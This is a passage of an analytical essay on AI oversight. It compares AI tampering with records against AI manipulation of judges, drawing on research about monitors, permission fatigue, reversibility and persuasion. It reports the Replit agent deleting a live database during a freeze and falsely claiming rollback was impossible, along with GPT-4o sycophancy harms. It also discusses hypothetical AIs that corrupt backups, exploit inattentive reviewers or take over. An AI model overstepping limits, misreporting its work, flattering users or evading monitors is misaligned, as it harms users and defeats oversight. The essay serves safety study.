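More recent work on faked records suggests checking the world again instead of studying the record more closely. *SciCheck* (2026) considers people who train an AI model for part of a run and invent the remaining statistics, basing them on their genuine figures and adding a realistic amount of noise. Three standard detectors ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. One of the same detectors scored 0.98 or higher at recognising altered training labels.

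*SciCheck* therefore adds spot-checks of individual segments. If a fraction s of the run is fake and the checker examines ten segments at random, the chance that the fabrication gets through is at most

(1 − s)¹⁰

This is about 11% for a run that is 20% fake and about 82% for a run that is 2% fake, so people will usually miss a small fabrication unless they check many more segments. The equivalent check for the shop would be to place some test orders and see whether the parcels arrive.

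### A fake that looks real from the inside

In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, considers a model that predicts what sensors will show after a given action. The readings might look good because things went well or because someone faked them. ARC hopes that the model uses different internal processes to predict good readings in these two cases, and that people could learn to tell the processes apart. But ARC also considers a worse possibility, that no efficient method could do this, even with full access to the model.

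ARC's analogy comes from prime numbers. Fermat's test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a smaller number a and seeing whether aⁿ divided by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes, but so do some numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, whichever a is chosen. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, one less than 561. Primes pass for a different reason, but the calculation doesn't reveal the difference. If an AI's whole idea of a prime number came from this test, it could offer 561 as a prime without lying. Similarly, a model might predict satisfied customers without containing anything that determines whether they are real.

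Mathematicians have better tests, one of which keeps halving the exponent. Both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, that last remainder would have to be 1 or 560, so 561 is not prime.

In every example ARC knew of where two clearly different causes produce the same output, a known efficient test can tell them apart. That is encouraging, but people had Fermat's test for primes long before they had better ones, and training might also find a weaker test first. ARC guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that a general rule guaranteeing an efficient test is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. But ARC also thought people might manage for a long time without a guarantee that covers every case, possibly even with systems well beyond human ability.

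If there is no efficient way to tell the two apart, neither asking the model for an honest answer nor studying its internal activity will help. One of ARC's alternatives is to add so many sensors that faking them all is harder than doing the job. ARC gives some support to the argument that tampering leaves traces, since it finds it hard to imagine a modern human rebellion succeeding without leaving any. People also wouldn't have to prove tampering, because they could reject any plan whose records looked odd in avoidable ways. But ARC points out that if a sensor reading is just whatever ends up in a data centre, a system that seized the data centre could erase all the evidence. Improving the sensors one failure at a time might also produce systems that work well for years and then fail catastrophically, much as Christiano feared.

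The problem may not be limited to sensors. A model that predicts a reviewer's approval might also contain nothing that separates approval of good code from approval of code that only looks good. With a reviewer, though, people can at least ask someone else to review the same code.

### Judges who have stopped looking

A second look helps more when people were careless the first time. Anthropic has published data on this from its coding agent, Claude Code, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. When Claude Code asks them to approve a whole plan, they reject 39%.

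Most commands are safe, so a careful user would approve most of them too. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Approving it did nothing.)

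The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which Anthropic now uses instead of most permission requests, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

This is evidence of inattention rather than manipulation, since nobody disguised the commands or argued for them. But a system that learned to manipulate its judge could exploit the same inattention by asking for many harmless permissions first, without having to be persuasive. And if a tired person accepts an openly dangerous command, a low rate of complaints from reviewers is weak evidence of the quality of what they approved.

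The published counts also show how the two judges' mistakes overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers missed 910 dangerous commands. The classifier caught 800 of those, or 88%, and missed the other 110. The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed. The classifier's catches support the argument that a bad approval is recoverable as long as the request stays on record for a different kind of judge to review.

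Anthropic sells Claude Code and was justifying a change to it, and the testers may have been careless because they weren't protecting their own projects. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) found the basic point convincing and agreed that constant requests wear people out, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and an AI model graded the harm.

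The classifier's design addresses manipulation more directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. The engineers removed these so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When they left in the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier got worse at catching dangerous actions.

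Without that information, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is trying to cancel. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to clean up some proposed changes didn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

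A shop reviewer could use the method by reading the code and rerunning the tests before looking at the system's explanation. The shop could also adapt the experiment by occasionally planting a known fault to see whether the reviewer catches it.

### Monitoring is getting harder

Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. A model's monitorability is how well such checks can catch it doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tracks the properties that make this possible, based on tests of new models before release. It reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

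As models reveal less of their reasoning, a monitor becomes less likely to catch the shop's system planning either to silence the log or to mention a test it never ran. The trend therefore gives neither side an advantage, but it makes checks that don't depend on the system's reasoning, such as comparing payments with parcels, more valuable.

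## Which kind of damage can be repaired?

Noticing a failure stops the losses from growing, but someone still has to fix the damage already done. The harm formula counts that damage as the work of repair (r) plus whatever nobody can repair (u). A common view is that mistaken words are easy to fix but mistaken actions may not be. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call a chatbot's errors "visible and recoverable" because a user can notice a wrong answer and discard it. They argue that when an AI agent can edit records or make payments, the same error can become a change that nobody can reverse.

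If they are right, a misled reviewer should be easier to correct than a tampered database. But users can only discard the errors they notice. If the shop reviewer believes a bluff, he approves the code, and his false belief leads to a change in the world when the code runs.

### Sorting actions by how to undo them

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes. Its examples come from databases and from git, a program that keeps the history of a software project.

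| Class | Can it be undone? | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Viewing the changes marked for the next save | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly | Saving those changes to the project's history | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Creating a new table in a database | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
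| R3, hard to recover | Only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes marked for the next save | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No | Overwriting data in a database | Never act alone |

Damage can be reversed exactly only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, whoever does the repair already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. Suppose the shop's system falsifies the sales figures overnight. If the owner notices before anyone else sees them and has yesterday's backup, she can undo the change completely. If she has already used the false figures to order stock and apply for a loan, restoring the file won't cancel the order or the application.

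Delay causes trouble even when no outsider is involved, because people keep working. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the whole file from a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work. A method that compared the saved copy with the later versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, this method changed nothing and left the agent's edit in place.

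The classes are less fixed than they appear in the table. Waghmare and Sufi reversed an R4 database change because they had saved the old values first, but they could not fully reverse an R1 save made while merging two versions of a project. Their ratings of real tools are also drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, the new ratings matched the drafts in 75 cases and were higher, meaning harder to undo, in 67.

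Researchers also disagree about whether sending an email, a very common action, can be repaired. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar four-class scheme and counts a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count deliberately delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. By their stricter standard, telling someone something is among the hardest actions to undo, which is nearly the opposite of the view that beliefs are the easy part to repair. The two papers differ on how well a correction repairs the effect of what someone has read.

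Zhai and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of changing course partway through a job:

cost = compensation for what the agent has done + work that it has to abandon

Suppose the shop's system is on a 12-step job, and in step 4 it emails customers the wrong delivery date. Whenever someone notices the mistake, the shop has to send a correction, but it has to redo two steps if they notice after step 5 and nine if they notice after step 12. Zhai and colleagues point out that a cleverer AI can't avoid the correction, because planning can't unsend an email. The shop can reduce the need for corrections only by changing the tools or the order of the work, for instance by holding all emails until the end.

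### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often AI agents take irreversible actions. It examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

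Anthropic's model Claude made these judgements using the context of each call, such as the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying data, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. Claude couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. It also judged each action separately, so it could have missed harm from a series of actions that each looked harmless. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where long runs of small edits can account for much of the count.

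A share of 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions in this sample. If an agent makes 100 calls during a job and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that the job includes at least one is about 55%. (The true share of jobs is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service.)

Most irreversible actions do no harm. For example, most emails to customers are ones the business wanted to send. But suppose agents make 100 million calls a day, 800,000 of them irreversible, and 1 in 10,000 of the irreversible ones is a serious mistake. That would be 80 serious mistakes a day that nobody can take back.

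The average is also a poor guide to the worst case. Christiano's argument about low-stakes settings depends on the most harm a single decision can do, and deleting a hospital's only copy of its records could do more harm than a great many bad emails. Anthropic also measured ordinary use, and a system that had learned to destroy evidence would take irreversible actions more often than one doing its job.

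### A deleted database that came back

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent made by Replit. The project was under a freeze, so the agent wasn't supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), it nevertheless wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted that it had run commands without permission and violated an explicit instruction to wait for human approval.

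In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, said that rolling a project back also reverses changes to its database.

The data was recovered, but accounts differ on who recovered it. Fortune reports that Lemkin did so manually, while Fast Company, in a passage quoted by *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company was separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and building a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

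These accounts don't show that the agent was pursuing a score, or that it knew its claim about the rollback was false, so the case is better evidence about repair than about motives. The false claim could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, which a saved copy made reversible. If Lemkin had believed the claim, he might have given up on the data or started rebuilding the records by hand. A later rollback would then have erased some of his new work, because it returns the whole project to an earlier point.

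Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew not to rely on such a statement and would have challenged it. Challenging it would have helped only because he had something to check it against. If the agent had really destroyed every version, scepticism would not have recovered the records.

### Correcting what people believe

Replit's rollback covers the agent's conversation as well as the code and the database. Zhai and colleagues build their theory on a similar division between an agent's context, which holds the information it is working with, and the outside world. The context is data, so people can always cut it back to an earlier point, which they can't do with a person's memory. They can only partly restore the outside world.

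How hard it is to repair a mistaken judgement therefore depends on whether the judge is an AI or a human. If an AI judge has read an explanation that describes a test that never happened, the shop can delete the explanation and have the judge grade the code again from a clean start. If developers have already trained a model on the bad grades, they will also have to retrain the model. With a human reviewer, the shop can only add new information and hope he gives it enough weight.

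Some of the effect fades without any correction. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted people again one month after they had discussed a political issue with GPT-4o, and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. That is far too slow to help a shop, because the reviewer's approval takes effect on the day he gives it. Political opinions may also fade differently from a belief that a particular test passed.

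Direct correction can work much faster. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. When a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these people that the AI had misled them and had an AI rebut each false claim in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

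These results strongly support the view that beliefs can be repaired, but the conditions were close to ideal. The researchers knew who had been misled, had a record of every false claim, and gave the correction in the same session. They measured its effect immediately, so the experiments can't show how long it lasted. Outside a laboratory, misled people would have to want a correction or at least come across one. That may be a problem, because people thought the AI that promoted conspiracies was more collaborative and made better arguments than the AI that argued against conspiracies.

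Other corrections have worked less well. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, 504 of 876 people shifted their opinions towards a piece of misinformation. After the researchers retracted it, 364 of them (72%) still held opinions biased in the same direction. The two studies used different topics and measures, so the gap may have several causes. One plausible explanation is that a retraction withdraws a claim without answering it point by point.

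A warning may achieve even less. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI offered biased suggestions for finishing their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most of them didn't notice the bias or its influence. Warning them before or after they wrote made no real difference. They had partly written the arguments themselves, and a general warning gave them no particular claim to reconsider.

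There is less evidence on whether corrections last. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments with 1,514 Americans in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events more than a fact sheet or an unrelated chat did. One to two months later, some analyses found an effect on different conspiracy beliefs, but others did not.

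This suggests that the shop should be specific when it corrects its reviewer. He is unlikely to change his mind about the checkout page if the shop only tells him that AI systems sometimes exaggerate, but he probably will if it shows him that the test in the explanation never ran and then places two orders for the last item while he watches. The shop can do this only if it has kept the explanation and knows which part was false.

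### Restoring a model and restoring its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. This was judge manipulation in the broad sense, with the users as the judges.

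OpenAI repaired the model quickly:

- On Thursday 24 April it began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday, it was clear from early use that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

This was possible because OpenAI still had the old model. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the old model, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Restoring an old copy of the shared file has the same problem, since it erases good work along with bad. OpenAI didn't release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

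Restoring the model also did nothing for users the update had already harmed. The steps in OpenAI's account all concern the model and how the company tests and announces future versions. None involves going back to the people who had used the update and correcting what it had told them. Someone who had quit a job on its advice would still have been out of work after OpenAI restored the model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some users recovered within hours, while for others the effects lasted weeks or months. Some of the cases fall outside the few days of the April update, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Still, the cases make it hard to argue that replacing the model ends the harm from a misleading conversation.

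In May 2025, after the withdrawal, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, that he had discovered mathematics that could break encryption. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he tried to warn the Canadian and US authorities, and began to doubt the discovery when nobody replied. He stopped believing in it after he took the claims to Google's Gemini chatbot, which eventually told him they were impossible. ChatGPT admitted that none of it was real only after that.

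Another user, James, had spent $900 on a computer to free what he thought was a conscious being. He recognised himself in a newspaper article about Brooks. In both cases the correction came from outside the conversation and changed what they believed, but it didn't undo all the harm. Brooks said he had suicidal thoughts and was still in therapy when he gave the interview. Other members of the support group he helped to found have dealt with the end of a marriage or a death in the family. People join such a group because something has gone badly wrong, so their experiences can't show how often this happens.

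### Why the same failure can be fixable or permanent

In these cases, whether an AI damaged records or misled a person was a poor guide to whether anyone could repair the harm. Lemkin lost a database and got it back. Some ChatGPT users abandoned their false beliefs, but others died or lost relationships that a correction couldn't restore.

The shop might well find tampering easier to fix than manipulation. If its system turns off the error log for a week, an employee can use the bank's list of payments to trace the missing orders in an afternoon. But if the system bluffs the reviewer into believing that nobody uses an old table of customer records, and he approves its deletion, the damage may be permanent. The shop keeps backups for 30 days, so it can easily restore the table within that time but not afterward.

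In that example, the outcome depends on whether a copy exists and whether someone looks for it in time. People also need a reason to look. The bank's list, the rollback Lemkin tried and the second chatbot Brooks consulted each supplied evidence outside the AI's control. A shop can therefore limit permanent harm by keeping backups for longer than its mistakes usually take to surface, and by storing them where its AI system can't reach them.

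Storing backups out of the system's reach matters because a future system might try to prevent the repair, though nobody has shown that Replit's agent or GPT-4o did this. If an outcome objective measures the shop's results over a whole year, a system that has falsified the sales records in March has a reason to corrupt the backups too. If it succeeds, the damage may be permanent even though the shop had planned for it. In the extreme case, humans would permanently lose control, and nobody would be able to restore anything.

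A system trained only for the reviewer's immediate rating has no such reason, but it does have a reason to discourage him from getting a second opinion first. If he approves something irreversible, the backups won't help.

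## What changes when one model serves millions of people?

Allan Brooks gave up his false discovery after consulting a second chatbot, which the first hadn't influenced. People who think judge manipulation is the worse failure worry that such independent sources will become scarce once a single model advises much of the public. Having millions of users makes N large in the harm formula, and the claim is that it also makes t longer, because the people who would have noticed one reviewer's mistake now make it themselves.

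### Five reviewers and one summary

Suppose the shop asks five people to review the checkout page, and each of them misses a given fault 20% of the time. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose all five read the same AI-written summary instead of the code, and the summary leaves out the fault 20% of the time. Each reviewer is as reliable as before, but they now fail together. Out of 100,000 faulty changes, 20,000 get past all five reviewers instead of 32. Taking a majority vote narrows the gap without closing it: 5.8% of faulty changes get past independent reviewers and 20% get past the ones who share a summary.

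The reviewers don't have to use the summary often for this to matter. If they read the code nine times out of ten and all fall back on the summary the tenth time, the chance that everyone misses the fault is

0.9 × 0.00032 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.020

That is about 63 times the risk with independent reviewers, and nearly all of it comes from the one time in ten. Adding five more reviewers with the same habit would leave the risk at 2%. But if the original five always used the summary, adding one person who ignores it and misses 20% of faults would cut the risk from 20% to 4%.

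A system that gains from approval has an incentive to leave out the faults that would lower its rating. Its omissions could therefore be more frequent and more serious than those in an honest summary, which might leave out faults more or less at random.

The comparison overstates how reliable people are, though, because real reviewers have similar training and find the same faults difficult. Five of them will miss a fault together more often than 1 time in 3,000. A shared model may also be much better than any of them. A shop whose only reviewer misses 20% of faults gains a lot from a summary that misses only 1%, but a shop loses if the summary replaces several checks that would have failed at different times.

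Failures can also be easier to notice and fix when one model serves many people. If a model misleads people in 1 conversation out of 10,000, a business with 500 customers may never find out. At 100 million conversations a day, the same failure will happen 10,000 times a day. The developer can then correct every copy with one update, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, but only if enough users realise that something is wrong and report it.

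### How usefulness earns trust

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, made an early version of the argument from scale in 2020. He expected AI to improve the tools people use to persuade each other, such as targeted advertising, news feeds and chatbots, possibly well before it could do most human work. A system that talks to millions of people could keep learning which approach works on which kind of person, whereas earlier propagandists learned slowly from poor data.

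Kokotajlo doubted that this would drive the world insane, and he expected defences to improve too. But he thought even a modest decline in public reasoning would make society worse at noticing and solving problems with AI. People might then lose their last chance to prevent an AI takeover long before it happened. He gave a 5% chance that the issue would matter more than AI alignment.

One reader suggested, more hopefully, that writing and radio had become more truthful as more people gained access to them. Kokotajlo answered that science, business and sports betting do seem to reward the truth, but that religion and politics don't. His answer suggests that the danger is greatest where the consequences of a mistake are slow to appear. The shop will find out about a broken checkout page however persuasive its AI system is, but a country may never find out that it chose the wrong policy.

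Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, explained in 2021 why an AI assistant might influence people where advertising fails to. She saw no clear evidence of an easy way to influence people on a large scale, and argued that evolution should have made them hard for strangers to manipulate. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but they have limited time. An AI assistant has plenty of time and doesn't remain a stranger. In one of her scenarios, it gives accurate answers about daily life, which its user can check, so he starts to trust it on questions he can't check. He also lets it summarise the news, so it selects which objections to its advice he reads.

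Barnes pointed out that developers who train a system on customers' feedback will tend to get one that tells customers what they want to hear, whether or not anyone intends it. But she guessed that persuasion as a separate problem was about a tenth as serious as the standard ways that alignment could fail. She also guessed that a quarter of the worst alignment failures would involve persuasion across a whole society, which means much of the danger she saw came from the two problems together.

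A 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, applies the argument to governments. Suppose an AI is trying to convince a busy politician that her longtime adviser is undermining her. The AI tells her this directly. She gets the same impression from her chief of staff, a think tank's report and emails from constituents, but much of this traces back to the same AI. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest counterarguments available. She also remembers that the last time she ignored its warning, her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

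The politician could distrust the AI on principle, but she would then work more slowly than rivals who trust it, and they might replace her. So even people who see the danger have a reason to give up their independence. A competing AI could expose the lie if it had a motive and someone had put it in a position to check. She would then have two trusted advisers who disagreed, and she might pick one, stop listening to both or dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake.

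The essay assumes a great deal: AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, training that fails to make it honest, rival models that may collude, and no countermeasures. Its most plausible assumption is that governments will adopt AI. In January 2026, for example, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

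### Is the problem persuasion or deference?

A critic of the essay replied that politicians already depend on biased experts. Technical advisers exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political leanings, yet nobody would call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The critic expected biased AI advisers to cause about as much trouble, unless decision-makers had to do what the AI recommended. That would happen if they could no longer understand the issues, even with help from rival advisers, and the simple default choices had become catastrophic.

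The essayist responded that a human adviser rarely influences many decision-makers at once, and that politicians used to judge mostly for themselves whether to believe their advisers. An AI assistant would reach far more decision-makers and would also summarise the documents and conversations they might use to check its advice. The critic accepted that the temptation to defer to very capable systems would be strong, but he thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for it, since the systems would gain influence by being right so often.

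The critic's distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. Limiting the length of an AI's explanations makes it less persuasive, but doesn't affect a politician who follows its advice without reading them. Training the AI to be honest would stop it from lying, but if everyone relies on it, an honest mistake will mislead the five reviewers as thoroughly as a lie. Deference makes judge manipulation easier, though it isn't itself manipulation.

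Another commenter gave the example of British police who banned Israeli fans from a football match, citing an earlier UK visit by the team. An AI had invented the visit. It hadn't argued with anyone, and the police had accepted its claim without checking it properly. People outside the police found the error and the local police chief resigned, so at that point independent sources could still expose a false claim.

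### What users reward

The best evidence on how often AI distorts the judgement of ordinary users comes from Anthropic's own product. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 rate about 1.5 million conversations that people had on Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. They looked for the potential to leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really the user's own, or with actions that went against the user's values. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe cases:

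- In about 1 in 1,300 conversations, the model did something like confirming a delusion or inventing information.
- In about 1 in 2,100, the user systematically handed moral judgements to the model.
- In about 1 in 6,000, the user let it make many personal decisions.

Sharma's team then looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the model wrote. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, they estimate that about 76,000 would have severe potential for false beliefs. At the 0.048% rate, a user would seem to have adopted a false belief in about 48,000 conversations a day.

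Distorted beliefs most often came from the model's flattering agreement. For example, users suggested that their relatives or the government were persecuting them, and the model told them they were right. Many kept asking for more. Anthropic concludes that users mostly gave up their judgement voluntarily, which fits the critic's emphasis on deference better than the idea that the AI sets out to persuade them.

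Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the model's advice in ways that went against their own values. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favourably. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher.

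This weakens the hope that problems will be found early because the model has many users. Tens of thousands of users a day may be going wrong, but if they are pleased with the result, they will rate it highly, and the developer will take those ratings as a reason to continue. Like the shop's reviewer, the developer is then relying on a signal that the system has corrupted without planning to.

The study gives less support to the idea that everyone will make the same mistake. A model that agrees with each user will confirm one person's suspicion of a neighbour and another's belief that he is a prophet. Those errors differ, so other people can still notice them. The five reviewers, by contrast, fail together because they all get the same false summary. Sharma's figures show that N is large, but they don't measure how often a model misleads many people about the same thing.

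The rates are also rough. More than 95% of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's, but that isn't a demanding standard on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations, not what people did afterwards, so they probably missed some of the harm. Moderate and severe cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and Anthropic can't identify why. The increase may reflect a change in who gives feedback.

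### A thousand small changes

Most of these conversations do little damage to anyone except the user, but small losses can add up, as Christiano conceded when he proposed the low-stakes setting. He gave the example of a society with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days.

Suppose each of 1,000 decisions reduces people's ability to oversee AI by 0.1%, and an auditor rejects any decision that reduces it by more than 1%. The auditor will approve all of them, and the remaining ability will be

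0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37% of what people started with. Retraining won't help unless someone recognises that the small losses were losses.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen across an economy. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, AI gradually replaces people in work, culture and other activities that keep society running. Institutions respond to human wishes partly because they need human workers, customers and voters, so people lose influence as they become less necessary. Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people who work with AI outcompete people who don't. If the AI distorts its users' judgement, work that no longer reflects human values could prevail while people still appear to be in charge.

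None of this requires an AI to lie, and failures other than judge manipulation could contribute. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes Christiano's 2019 account, in which machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure" and this causes "a slow-rolling catastrophe". That danger comes from outcome objectives. If the shop's system improves its scores a little each month by turning away difficult customers, the harm is as gradual as a slow loss of judgement, and the logs, though accurate, show it as progress. So the possibility of gradual decline is a reason to worry about small failures of both kinds.

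*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while human power declines. The criticism has some force, because building better AI takes chip factories, power stations and working financial markets, and a society whose institutions were decaying might struggle to maintain them. Such a breakdown could slow AI down and alert people that something was wrong, but it would also do a lot of harm.

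### Many copies tampering at once

Correlated failure can make world tampering worse too. The shop can catch a silenced error log only if the bank's and the warehouse's records are still accurate. Suppose the three organisations each use a different AI system, each with an independent 1% chance of falsifying its records in a given month. The chance that all three do so in the same month is 1 in a million. If the systems are copies of one model, and whatever prompts one copy to tamper also prompts the others, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

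Using the same model everywhere would also weaken AI monitors. If the shop uses a second copy of the model to watch the first, the second copy may miss the tampering because it has the same blind spots, or ignore it because training gave it the same incentives.

In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes the route to catastrophe he considers most likely. In this scenario, people have deployed AI systems extremely widely, and many of them fail at the same time instead of one behaving badly on its own.

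Tampering, however, is harder to spread than a misleading summary. The bank's copy has no obvious reason to hide the shop's missing parcels, since its own score depends on something else. To help, it would need permission to edit the right records, and either a goal in common with the shop's copy or some way to gain from helping it. A misleading summary needs none of this, because the same model gives similar answers to everyone who asks, and the people asking already want its opinion.

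The shop can protect itself from both failures by using a different developer's model for the second check and keeping at least one check that involves no AI. The essay on persuasive AI similarly recommends that governments set up competing AIs to catch each other's lies, and that they avoid giving one AI a large memory shared across departments. These precautions take money and time, so organisations that skip them may get ahead until something goes wrong.

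### How companies and regulators rank the risks

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main dangers to test for before releasing a model, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now focuses most closely on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To join this list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

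OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet the conditions, but doesn't specify which ones it fails. It also says that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it will instead rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

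The last of the five conditions is close to the view that judge manipulation is less dangerous because people can correct it. But OpenAI's wording also covers slow harm that nobody can repair. If the argument from scale is right, the loss of independent judgement could be that kind of harm. It would still be very hard to measure before a model's release, because it depends on how millions of people come to use the model over several years.

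Google DeepMind moved in the other direction. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) still describes it as exploratory.

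The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has also led OpenAI to take up manipulation again. The code lists harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the code and a Californian law, covers both. It divides loss of control into three levels of increasing danger, most of them provisional, but sets no levels for manipulation. OpenAI says it is still working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

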